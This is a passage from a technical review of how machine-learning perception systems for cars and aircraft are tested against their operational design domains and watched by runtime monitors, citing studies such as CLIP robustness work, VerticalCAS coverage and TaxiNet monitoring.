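Rare situations also take a long time to appear in logs. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, warned about this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Developers often improve a vehicle by driving it until something goes wrong and then fixing the problem. This works well if a few kinds of problem cause most of the trouble. If there are very many kinds and each is very rare, which engineers call a long or heavy tail, this method may never make the vehicle safe enough. In a later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman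 asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is one of these rare cases.

A fleet is slow to encounter the many rare kinds of surprise. Suppose the k-th most common kind makes up a share of all surprises proportional to 1/k², so the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first. After n surprises, the fleet has encountered about 1.4√n kinds, and the probability that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 0.69/√n.

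| Surprises logged | Kinds found | Chance that the next one is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,380 | 0.07% |

The fleet needs a hundred times as much data to make new kinds of surprise ten times as rare. If there were only ten kinds, all equally common, the chance that the next surprise would be of a new kind would fall to 0.003 per cent after the first 100 surprises.

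If a surprise occurs every 1,000 miles, the fleet encounters 10,000 of them in 10 million miles. By then, it still encounters a new kind of surprise about every 145,000 miles, or about seven times a week if it drives a million miles a week. After a billion miles, at the same weekly mileage, it encounters a new kind about every ten days.

The 1/k² curve is an assumption, and nobody knows the true curve for public roads. A new kind of surprise also doesn't always cause a failure. A detector may well recognise the child in the raincoat even if its training data included no such example. If it handles nine out of ten new kinds, it fails on them a tenth as often as a detector that handles none. Under the assumed curve, though, the fleet still needs a hundred times as much data for each further tenfold reduction in those failures.

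The importance of the remaining cases depends on both their severity and their frequency. Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare event with severe consequences can affect safety as much as a common event with mild ones. Developers cannot look up the severity of an event that is not in any log. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* accepts that technical measures may make a vehicle acceptably safe despite a heavy tail, but warns developers not to ignore the risk that remains after deployment.

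### Retraining and lost evidence

When a company retrains its detector on the situations in its logs, it gets a new model that has never been on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman lists weaknesses in arguments that rely on accumulated mileage, including that every software update and continual changes in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

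A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 55 weeks to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the company updates the software every week and each version counts as a new system, no version is driven more than 5 million miles.

Some evidence survives an update. A company that has kept its labelled test photographs can run the new model on them, and they remain a fair test as long as the developers have not trained the model on them or chosen it for its score on them. Developers have a strong reason to train on photographs from the logs, since the scenes that the detector got wrong are the most useful training data. If they train the new model on a photograph of a child whom the old model missed, that photograph can no longer provide independent evidence about the new model.

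Miles on the road are harder to reuse. The new model might have braked at other moments, and the car would then have met different traffic. For single images, though, developers can limit the damage by comparing the two models. Wherever both give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + d

where d is the fraction of images on which they differ. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old model's error rate was below 0.01 per cent, and the two models differ on 0.5 per cent of logged images. The new model's error rate could then be as high as 0.51 per cent, or 51 times the old limit. The company can lower this figure by having people check the images on which the models differ, which is one image in 200.

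A similar average score is not enough to show that the old evidence still applies. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 copies of one image classifier.

### What varied training data has achieved

The case for relying on more data is much stronger when the data adds new kinds of examples. CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Earlier classifiers, trained on the ImageNet collection, typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to resemble the original test set. CLIP lost 6. It also lost less accuracy than the earlier classifiers on sketches, artworks and household objects against unusual backgrounds. Years of research into better training methods had not achieved this.

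Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible explanations: the number of images, their variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing and the mathematical objective used in training. They had to separate robustness from plain accuracy, since a more accurate model usually does better on every test set. Their measure is

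ρ = accuracy on the new test set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

where β gives the accuracy on the new test set that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. For example, if models that score 75 per cent on ImageNet usually score 63 per cent on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75 and 69 has a ρ of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions by recovering the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. The team then collected nearly 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which were more varied than ImageNet's. They trained a network on the images alone and used the captions only for simple word matches to teach it the ImageNet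 categories. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the other test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with their full captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. Both models were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

The number of images did not explain the robustness either. Earlier studies had removed training images at random, which lowered accuracy but left ρ unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training data. A later study, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), still called the cause an open question. If Fang and colleagues are right, a million more photographs of dry Munich streets would make the detector more accurate there, while more varied photographs would help it elsewhere.

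This is good evidence that a model can work on inputs unlike the test sets its developers had in mind. Part of the explanation may be that the inputs were less new than they seemed. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 models that classify or generate images, and five datasets used to train such models. It listed 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of bird or car, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in both an image and its caption.

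Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept improved performance on that concept by roughly the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 5 points of accuracy, the next 5 points take 9,000 more examples and the 5 after that take 90,000. The pattern held without the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and also in a dataset made entirely of synthetic images.

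More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored lower on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Larger models were closing the gap. Among the most capable ones, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

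The datasets also tended to lack the same things. The researchers compared four that had been collected and filtered in different ways, yet the concept frequencies of any two had a correlation between 0.63 and 0.97. A developer who adds another large web dataset may therefore get many more examples of common things but few of the missing ones.

Adding data from a new source can make a model worse. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images, and treated them as four hospitals. They trained one network to detect a disease using images from one hospital, trained another using images from that hospital and a second one, and tested both networks at both hospitals. For each network they recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.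 Adding the second hospital's images reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though two of the four groups came from that hospital.

Compton and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8 per cent of the images in one hospital's collection and 1.3 per cent in another's. A network trained on both can improve its training score by recognising which hospital an image came from and predicting pneumonia more often for the first. This makes it more accurate for sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but less accurate for the other two groups. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 cases. Balancing the training data so that both hospitals had the same proportion of sick patients often helped, but not always.

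In the other 57 per cent of comparisons the lowest accuracy did not fall, but these networks were poor to begin with. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was 16 per cent. The study shows that developers cannot assume added data will improve accuracy for every group, though it does not show that added data usually does harm. Compton and colleagues found the damage only because they had specified which hospitals and patients to check.

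The models in all three studies are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more direct test for vehicles would be to run a driving system in a city missing from its training data. Hasan and colleagues ran a small version of this test with pedestrian detectors. The detector trained on more varied streets did better in places outside its training data, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding about variety. Waymo's crash rates show that one driving system can work in several cities, but not how well it would have driven in each city before the company prepared for it.

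Developers who want varied data have to decide what should vary. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking the list of conditions to vary from the operating domain and collecting examples across each one. Collecting a billion images from the web avoids that decision, but the mix then depends on what people happen to photograph and publish.

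Suppose the Munich company trains a new detector on a billion such images. It will probably work in Oslo, in light snow and on many streets that nobody at the company has seen, and customers would be right to prefer it to the old one. But the billion images do not show how thick fog has to be before the detector starts to miss people. The company can find out by testing it in increasingly thick fog until the miss rate passes the limit. It can run this test because someone has named fog as a condition, and it would also have to name and test low sun, heavy rain and every other condition that might matter.

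## How an operating domain is written down and covered by tests

Before the Munich company can know which images to collect, someone has to go beyond naming fog as a condition and decide how to measure it, how thick it may get and whether the limit depends on the car's speed. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) shows how to write such decisions precisely enough to check them.

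### Attributes, values and exclusions

Engineers first choose attributes of the world and list the values that each can take. Shakeri's example is an automated car that may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a number. Three statements then define the operating domain:

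- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed ≤ 60 km/h

Each statement in the definition of an operating domain is either true or false at a given time and place, so a tester can tell whether a recorded moment lies inside the domain.

The engineers also choose the level of detail. Shakeri notes that one standard might list the type of asphalt, because it affects how a vehicle handles, while another might leave it out as too detailed.

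Separate limits on each attribute can permit combinations that the system cannot handle. Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of one second. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops within v + v²/10 metres. This must not exceed s, the distance in metres at which its camera can make out a person in the fog:

v + v²/10 ≤ s

If the camera can see 45 metres ahead, the car can drive at 60 km/h, but it must stay below 47 km/h if the camera can see only 30 metres. A domain that allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and visibility down to 30 metres would wrongly permit driving at 60 km/h with 30 metres of visibility. Christensen and colleagues call the list of parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of a domain, and they call the relations between the parameters its ontology.

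### Road scenarios and flight data

SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving terminology, defines an operating domain as the conditions a system is designed for, including the environment, region, time of day, and features of the traffic and road. This definition is widely quoted, but Shakeri objects that the standard does not explain what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is, so two engineering teams may interpret it differently.

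ISO 34503 provides a classified list of attributes that engineers can choose from when they define an operational design domain (ODD). Shakeri objects only to its title, which calls the list a taxonomy of the ODD. The list describes roads in general, whereas an ODD is specific to one vehicle and changes when the manufacturer fits a different sensor.

Car makers usually turn the domain into scenarios. In an example from Christensen and colleagues, driving at night in the rain becomes a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with rain and cloud cover above zero. Engineers call these ranges a logical scenario. A concrete scenario fixes the starting values, such as 11 p.m. and 4 millimetres of rain an hour, and then plays out as a series of scenes.

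In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe a different approach for aviation, which classifies the data that a model may receive. Aircraft engineers already write down the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work and allocate part of them to each subsystem. Kaakai and colleagues extend this allocation to the learned model. They group the operating parameters into conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature and wind; the state of the aircraft itself, such as altitude and speed; and the health of its parts, such as whether a sensor has failed.

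One example is a component that works during takeoff. Its domain covers speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The designers have too few records of takeoffs below sea level to train a model on them, so they limit the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. At airports below sea level, the component must use something other than the model. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the designers must either exclude them or raise the limit.

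| Speed and altitude | Status |
|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | On the edge of the model's domain |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Inside the component's domain, outside the model's |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 feet | Within both limits, but impossible because no runway is that high |
| Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 feet | Outside the domain, but a data error makes it look normal |

This classification lets engineers check single inputs and decide in advance how to handle each kind. It is less useful for describing the order of events. When a child runs out from behind a parked van, every video frame may show permitted conditions, and the danger comes from how quickly the scene changes. A scenario describes that sequence, which may be why scenarios suit road driving. Engineers can use scenarios together with the classification, since a scenario is also a series of points in the domain.

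### What the standards ask of the data

Once engineers have defined the operating domain, they derive data requirements from it. AMLAS, the guidance for autonomous systems by Hawkins and colleagues, requires developers to describe the operating environment explicitly and to set requirements for four properties of the data.

| Property | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | X-ray images represent those from the types of machine in use in UK hospitals |
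| Completeness | Street images include sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting |
| Accuracy | Labels record a pedestrian's position as the point of the body nearest the road |
| Balance | The data include enough patients of each sex |

The last requirement responds to a model for predicting kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6 per cent of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to explain in writing why their data requirements are sufficient. Developers must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for the final verification.

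Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) make similar recommendations in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, written for a working group that included Thales, Safran and the French railways. Developers must name the variables that characterise the domain and be able to trace the training and test sets to it. The training set may overrepresent takeoffs and landings, because these are harder to learn, but a test set that measures performance in use must contain each condition in the expected proportion.

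Cappi and colleagues also show that nobody can judge bias in a dataset without knowing the task. In their example, every cat sits indoors beside a food bowl and every dog stands outside on grass. A program that has to tell cats from dogs could learn to recognise food bowls instead. For a program that detects animals that are eating, the bowls would not be a bias.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that test data must cover the whole operating domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (quoted in Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*). EASA suggests dividing the domain into small blocks and checking how much data falls into each, but it does not specify how to demonstrate completeness.

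Kaakai and colleagues found that standards for road vehicles define an operating domain consistently. These standards included ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, which was then still a draft. Defining the domain does not show that the system is safe inside it. Christensen and colleagues treat demonstrating safety as separate work and refer to ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of a vehicle's intended functions.

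### A runway detector

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, follow these steps for a neural network that finds runways in images from an aircraft's camera. Durand and Dubois worked for Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their hazard analysis limits the probability that the network misses the runway to 10⁻⁴ per approach. This limit is far looser than the 10⁻⁹ for a failure that could destroy the aircraft, because satellite navigation and other systems also guide the aircraft and can contradict the network's output.

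The demonstration describes the domain with two numbers, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and gives each a probability distribution. The angle lies between 1 and 7 degrees and is usually close to 3. The distance is at most 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres), and shorter distances are more likely. A search program runs the detector on simulated images from chosen points in this domain and fits a statistical model of where the detector fails.

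The program estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had stopped it early to show what a developer should do when the estimate exceeds the limit. The developer can improve the detector or narrow the domain, for example by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which Durand and colleagues say could bring the failure probability within the limit.

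The estimate depends on how the team weighted the distances. About 82 per cent of the cases in its distribution lie within 2 nautical miles, but an aircraft approaching at a steady speed spends equal time in the nearer and farther 2 miles. If the detector failed only in the farther half, and equally often throughout it, weighting both halves equally would raise the estimate from 0.58 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

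Durand and colleagues also propose training the detector on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land. These are the runways at the 65 airports Xwing's cargo airline served and at the alternates used when a flight diverts. They call this approach "healthy" overfitting. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on others, which does less harm here because the aircraft is not supposed to land on any other runway.

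A team can photograph every runway on a closed list, such as one covering 65 airports and their alternates, whereas a fleet on public roads keeps encountering new kinds of unexpected situations. The team can then claim that the detector has been shown every runway, without having to argue that it will recognise an unfamiliar one. The claim stops being true when an airport repaints its markings or the airline adds a destination, but someone can notice either change.

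Questions remain about the weather, the light and the traffic on the ground. The real training images came from 45 flights, so the cameras can have recorded each runway in only a few kinds of weather. The developers added 5,000 synthetic images to fill gaps. The final test set held 3,488 images from nine flights. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁴ by testing alone would take roughly 30,000 independent approaches. The argument therefore relies on the simulator, which Durand and colleagues want developers to validate with test flights.

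### Too many combinations

The combinations of two attributes are easy to search, but twenty attributes with five values each give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. A simulator running a million tests a second would take about three years to try each one once.

Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of values. Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values. Fifty well-chosen tests can cover all 4,750 combinations. But any three attributes have 125 combinations, so 50 tests must miss at least 75 of them. For example, the tests might combine darkness with rain, rain with a worn road marking, and darkness with a worn marking, but never all three.

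Stefani and colleagues, most of them from the group that derives domains from data, instead reduce the number of combinations and then require a test in each one that remains. Their method has these steps:

1. Group related attributes, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow.
2. Find out which attributes depend on one another.
3. Use these dependencies to exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless.
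4. Divide each remaining range into intervals, with finer ones where small differences matter more for safety.
5. List every combination of intervals that contains no test.

Coverage is the fraction of the remaining combinations that have at least one test. Stefani and colleagues accept only a coverage of 1.

They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter.

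| Variable | Intervals at first | Intervals in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude, up to 1,500 feet either way | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach, up to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The grouping step was skipped because there were so few variables. Leaving out the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level removed 99.7 per cent of the combinations, the largest reduction. Two rules then removed 60.2 per cent of the rest, leaving 76,416.

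One rule excludes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in the time left. If the own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means a vertical distance below 100 feet, the largest relevant difference in altitude with t seconds left is

h(t) = min(1,500, 100 + 53t) feet

With 10 seconds left, this is about 630 feet. With 26 seconds or more left, the whole range matters. The other rule excludes encounters where the aircraft are moving apart, for example because the lower one is descending.

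Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for the altitude rule, which allows for the fastest possible climb or descent. But the rule about diverging aircraft assumes that the own aircraft keeps moving in the same direction, and the system exists to change that direction. If the own aircraft is 200 feet below the other and slowly descending with 20 seconds left, a wrong advisory to climb could turn a harmless encounter into a collision, and no test on the list would reveal this. The published totals are consistent with the altitude rule removing about a fifth of the combinations and the divergence rule then removing half of the rest, so most of the reduction depends on the weaker assumption.

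Ignoring the previous advice during testing could also leave whole neural networks untried in ACAS Xu, the related system that Katz and colleagues verified, because that advice helps determine which network runs.

Stefani and colleagues then checked data from simulations they had run earlier for other purposes. The 1.97 million recorded states covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, an average of about 305 states each. With the two rules applied, the data covered 2,001 of 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The method lists the other 74,415, and engineers can turn each into a new simulated encounter. Another million states from the same simulations might have covered few of these missing combinations.

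A combination counts as covered once one test falls into it, even if the system gives the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases within every combination, testers would need 299 failure-free tests in each, or about 23 million tests in total.

### How often each combination occurs

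Coverage counts a common combination and a very rare one equally. For his customer's 90 per cent guarantee, Wiesbrock also needed the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany. He extends this approach to whole operating domains with a "probabilistically extended ontology", a structured description of the domain that gives every combination a probability. A program then draws test cases at random according to these probabilities.

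His main example is a train that has to detect obstacles. A track consists of sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and high-speed lines have fewer tight curves than regional ones. Signals have a type, a state and a position along the track. Weather, roads and people add more attributes, some of which depend on others. For example, skiers are unlikely in a hot, dry region.

Twenty attributes with five values each have 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations, too many for anyone to write down their probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock instead asks experts for the frequency of each value on its own, which takes 80 independent numbers, and for a simple description of how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities.

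Dependencies between conditions can change the overall failure rate considerably. Suppose it rains 20 per cent of the time and visibility is poor 25 per cent of the time. The two could occur together anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of the time. If a detector misses 10 per cent of people when both occur and nobody otherwise, its overall miss rate could be from 0 to 2 per cent. Treating the two conditions as independent would give 0.5 per cent.

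EASA asks for tests that are both representative and complete. Random tests are representative but take a long time to become complete. Even if all 76,416 VerticalCAS combinations were equally common, covering every one would take about 900,000 random draws on average, and rare combinations would take much longer. To achieve both, a team can test each combination deliberately and weight the results by Wiesbrock's probabilities, provided it runs enough tests in the combinations that matter most.

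Wiesbrock also proposes that engineers keep dividing the domain until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. If a detector misses people in dark coats more often than people in light ones, the class "pedestrian at night" is too broad. He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing the domain as finely as they can, since even a rough model of the population is better than none.

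### Human categories and the model's own

Wiesbrock's stopping rule assumes that categories such as rain or a dark coat separate the inputs on which a model fails from those on which it succeeds. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt this. People describe a domain in terms of roads and weather, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and conditions difficult for people need not be difficult for the network. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a widely used detector that labelled a painting on a building's wall as a bus.

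Ryan and McDermid mention the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle, and the system kept changing its classification of her and losing track of her path. They argue that a more precise domain, more tests of unusual cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it actually works, then design safeguards for the gaps.

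Ryan and McDermid's two-page position paper reports no experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. But other evidence supports their premise. The network that Burton and colleagues described changed its answer from person to road sign between two video frames that looked the same to a human. Both frames would fall under the same combination of conditions in any human description, so testing one could miss the failure in the other. Stefani and colleagues concede that covering the described conditions does not guarantee that tests cover a network's internal representation evenly.

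The objection weakens the inference from one successful test to a whole class of conditions. A description in human terms is still needed, because a pilot or an authority has to know where the system may be used. A driver could not follow an instruction to avoid streets that produce certain patterns of activity in a network. Ryan and McDermid themselves start with a domain in human terms and want to translate what they learn about the network back into those terms.

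Durand and colleagues do something similar on a small scale when they search for the distances and angles at which their detector fails. The search gives engineers a readable map of the detector's weaknesses, but only those that depend on the attributes searched. If a particular pattern of tyre marks caused the detector to fail, the failures would appear random.

### Domains derived from data

Christensen and colleagues tested their method of calculating a domain from recorded conditions on two collision-avoidance systems that already had hand-written domains. In every case, more than 99 per cent of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the hand-written domain. But it accepted only 46 to 66 per cent of the test conditions that belonged there, because large parts of the domain were missing from the recordings. Half of the test conditions were small variations on recorded ones, so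 the method probably recovered an even smaller share of the whole domain.

Their method is much safer than drawing the tightest convex boundary around the data, which includes any gaps in the middle. In one test, they deliberately left a region out of the data. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of the points in that region, while their method accepted 4.2 per cent. When they supplied points from the region as examples of what to exclude, their method's figure fell to 0.55 per cent.

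A domain derived in this way describes the conditions in which the system has operated. Christensen and colleagues point out that it therefore includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes safe ones that were not. If the Munich company applied the method to its photographs, the domain would exclude snow, whether or not the company intended that.

Coverage is also a much weaker check if a company derives the domain from its recordings and tests the system on the same recordings, because the tests are then almost certain to cover the domain. The VerticalCAS study found 74,415 gaps because it defined the ranges independently of the states the simulations had visited. Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support experts, and to help most where little expert knowledge exists. For example, an expert could compare the derived domain with a written one and ask for a reason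 wherever the two differ.

### Attributes missing from the list

Test coverage is measured against the attributes listed in the written domain, so a coverage figure cannot show that an important attribute is missing. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians when the camera lens is clean and 20 per cent when it is dirty, but the domain does not list dirt as an attribute. The testers use a clean camera and cover every listed combination. They report a miss rate of 1 per cent and no untested share of use. If the lens is dirty for 10 per cent of use, the untested share is 10 per cent and the overall miss rate is 2.9 per cent.

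Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data because they lie inside the domain as listed but would lie outside it if the list of parameters were complete. In the takeoff example, the domain is defined only by speed and altitude. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained on cool days may receive a permitted speed and altitude on a hot day and give an answer suited to cool weather.

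Engineers may also make the opposite error by treating a cargo aircraft's fast takeoff as an irrelevant outlier when it belongs in the domain. Kaakai and colleagues want developers to study outliers found in service and correct the domain when necessary.

Standard lists of attributes reduce the risk of an omission, because a team that works through one has to give a reason for each item it leaves out. Recordings from real use can also cover conditions that nobody thought to list. If testers choose images at random from the cameras of working cars, dirty lenses will appear in roughly their true proportion, and the measured miss rate will include their effect, although the testers may not know the cause. Tests built only from the list can miss such conditions, which is a good reason to combine the two.

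An omitted attribute also weakens any monitor that checks for departures from the domain. Kaakai and colleagues note that such a monitor may not detect novelty data, because if engineers could measure the relevant feature in operation, they would have included it in the domain. The monitor can still catch the effect if the model's output falls outside a plausible range. If the output is wrong but plausible, the system will continue operating without detecting the error.

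## How a system can tell that it has left its domain

A company that has tested its detector on dry streets can state a miss rate for dry streets. Passengers can rely on that rate only if the streets stay dry or the car detects rain and stops depending on the detector. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes that engineers also use a vehicle's operating domain to require that the vehicle detect when the defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. The component that detects the change is called a runtime monitor.

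### At the edge of the domain

ISO 34503, as Shakeri quotes it, calls monitoring essential because an automated car needs it to choose its response. The car can issue a transition demand, which asks a human driver to take over, or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must stop by itself or get help from remote staff.

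The monitor usually has to signal before the car leaves its domain. The car in the fog example must slow from 60 to 47 km/h when visibility falls from 45 to 30 metres. Slowing down takes about 27 metres, including its one-second delay, so the monitor has to signal at least that far before the fog thickens.

Stopping a car is safe in a car park but dangerous on a level crossing, so engineers have to decide what counts as a safe state in each part of the domain.

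### Checking the declared conditions

One kind of monitor measures the declared attributes, such as location, rain and speed, and checks each against its limit. For Shakeri's motorway car, it would check the statements about road type, pedestrians and speed, and raise an alarm if any was false. An engineer can read the rules, feed in values and see why the monitor raised an alarm.

A monitor that checks whether a car is inside its operating domain fails when a measurement is wrong or missing, for example because a map is out of date or a rain sensor is blocked. Checking that there are no pedestrians is harder still, because it depends on a pedestrian detector. If the detector misses a person on the motorway, the monitor will wrongly report that the car is inside its domain.

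Sun's *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* describes a monitor that does more than a yes-or-no check. During driving, it uses the probability of failure found in testing for each known condition to make its warnings more accurate.

### Judging whether an input is unfamiliar

The other kind of monitor calculates how unusual the model's input is, or how unusual the values that the input produces inside the network are. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A simple version raises an alarm when the network gives a low probability to its most probable answer. Another measures how far the network's internal values are from those of the training examples. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, includes an out-of-distribution detector.

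An unfamiliarity monitor might catch the dirty lens even if no one had listed dirt. But it can raise an alarm at a new advertisement that has no effect on the detector, or accept an ordinary-looking image that the detector gets wrong.

Familiarity is also an unreliable sign that an input is inside the domain. If a company permits driving in snow but has few photographs of it, the monitor may reject snow even though it is inside the domain. If the company permits driving only by day but trained its detector partly on night photographs, the monitor may accept night scenes because they look familiar.

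### A monitor learned from simulated failures

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a monitor when engineers can name relevant conditions but do not know the limits. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. The team treated the network as a black box.

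They built the monitor in five steps:

1. Describe the environment in a short program. The time was between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., it rained in a third of cases, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. Draw cases from this program and run them in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there.
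3. Keep only data that a real aircraft could measure reliably. Torfah and colleagues advise against using the camera images or the network's output, since these are what the monitor is supposed to check.
4. Label each moment by what happened soon afterwards. After a gap of five time steps, the aircraft had to meet the requirement in at least eight of the next ten.
5. Fit a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about the conditions, to predict the label.

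They labelled data from 500 simulations and weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, though it would also raise more false alarms.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when the aircraft cast no shadow. An earlier manual analysis had found the same weakness.

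With this monitor in place, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet from the runway's start, where long black skid marks covered the centre line. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the monitor's data and had it use ten time steps at once, since the aircraft could recover from a small patch. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps over skid marks, and a substitute controller brought the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor then switched back to TaxiNet.

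Torfah and colleagues demonstrate the method well, but they describe typical runs and do not count the monitor's misses and false alarms. The substitute controller was a simple imitation of a human pilot, so the runs do not show that a real pilot would take over in time. A real aircraft would also need a way to detect skid marks without relying on TaxiNet.

The method sets the domain's boundary by whether the aircraft met its requirement, which is better than merely outlining past recordings. Its statistical guarantee is that, with enough simulations, the monitor will probably be right about most sequences of events like those the environment program generates. The program included no snow, so the guarantee does not cover a snowy runway.

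### Misses and false alarms

A monitor that always raises an alarm never misses a violation, but it also never lets the system run. In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) therefore measures both how often a car violates its requirement and how often the monitor raises an alarm. Cluitmans applies a version of Torfah and colleagues' method to a simulated car approaching a parked one. In simple scenarios, collisions became very rare and the alarm rate was stable, but in more complex ones the alarm rate was very high compared with the number of collisions. Cluitmans also points out that a correct alarm can come too late for the car to stop.

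The effect of a monitor on safety can be calculated. Suppose that 5 per cent of a car's use falls outside its domain and that the company has tested every kind of input inside. The detector's error rate inside is 1 per cent. The monitor misses a fraction m of the outside cases and raises a false alarm in a fraction f of the inside ones. If the car relies on the detector only when there is no alarm, the untested share of that remaining use is

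ε′ = εm / [εm + (1 − ε)(1 − f)]

Out of 100,000 moments, 5,000 are outside the domain. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of these (m) and raises false alarms in 2 per cent of the moments inside the domain (f), it misses 500 moments and raises 1,900 false alarms. The car then relies on the detector in 93,600 moments, of which 500, or 0.53 per cent, are outside the domain. This lowers the bound on the error rate, calculated from the untested share, from 5.95 to 1.53 per cent.

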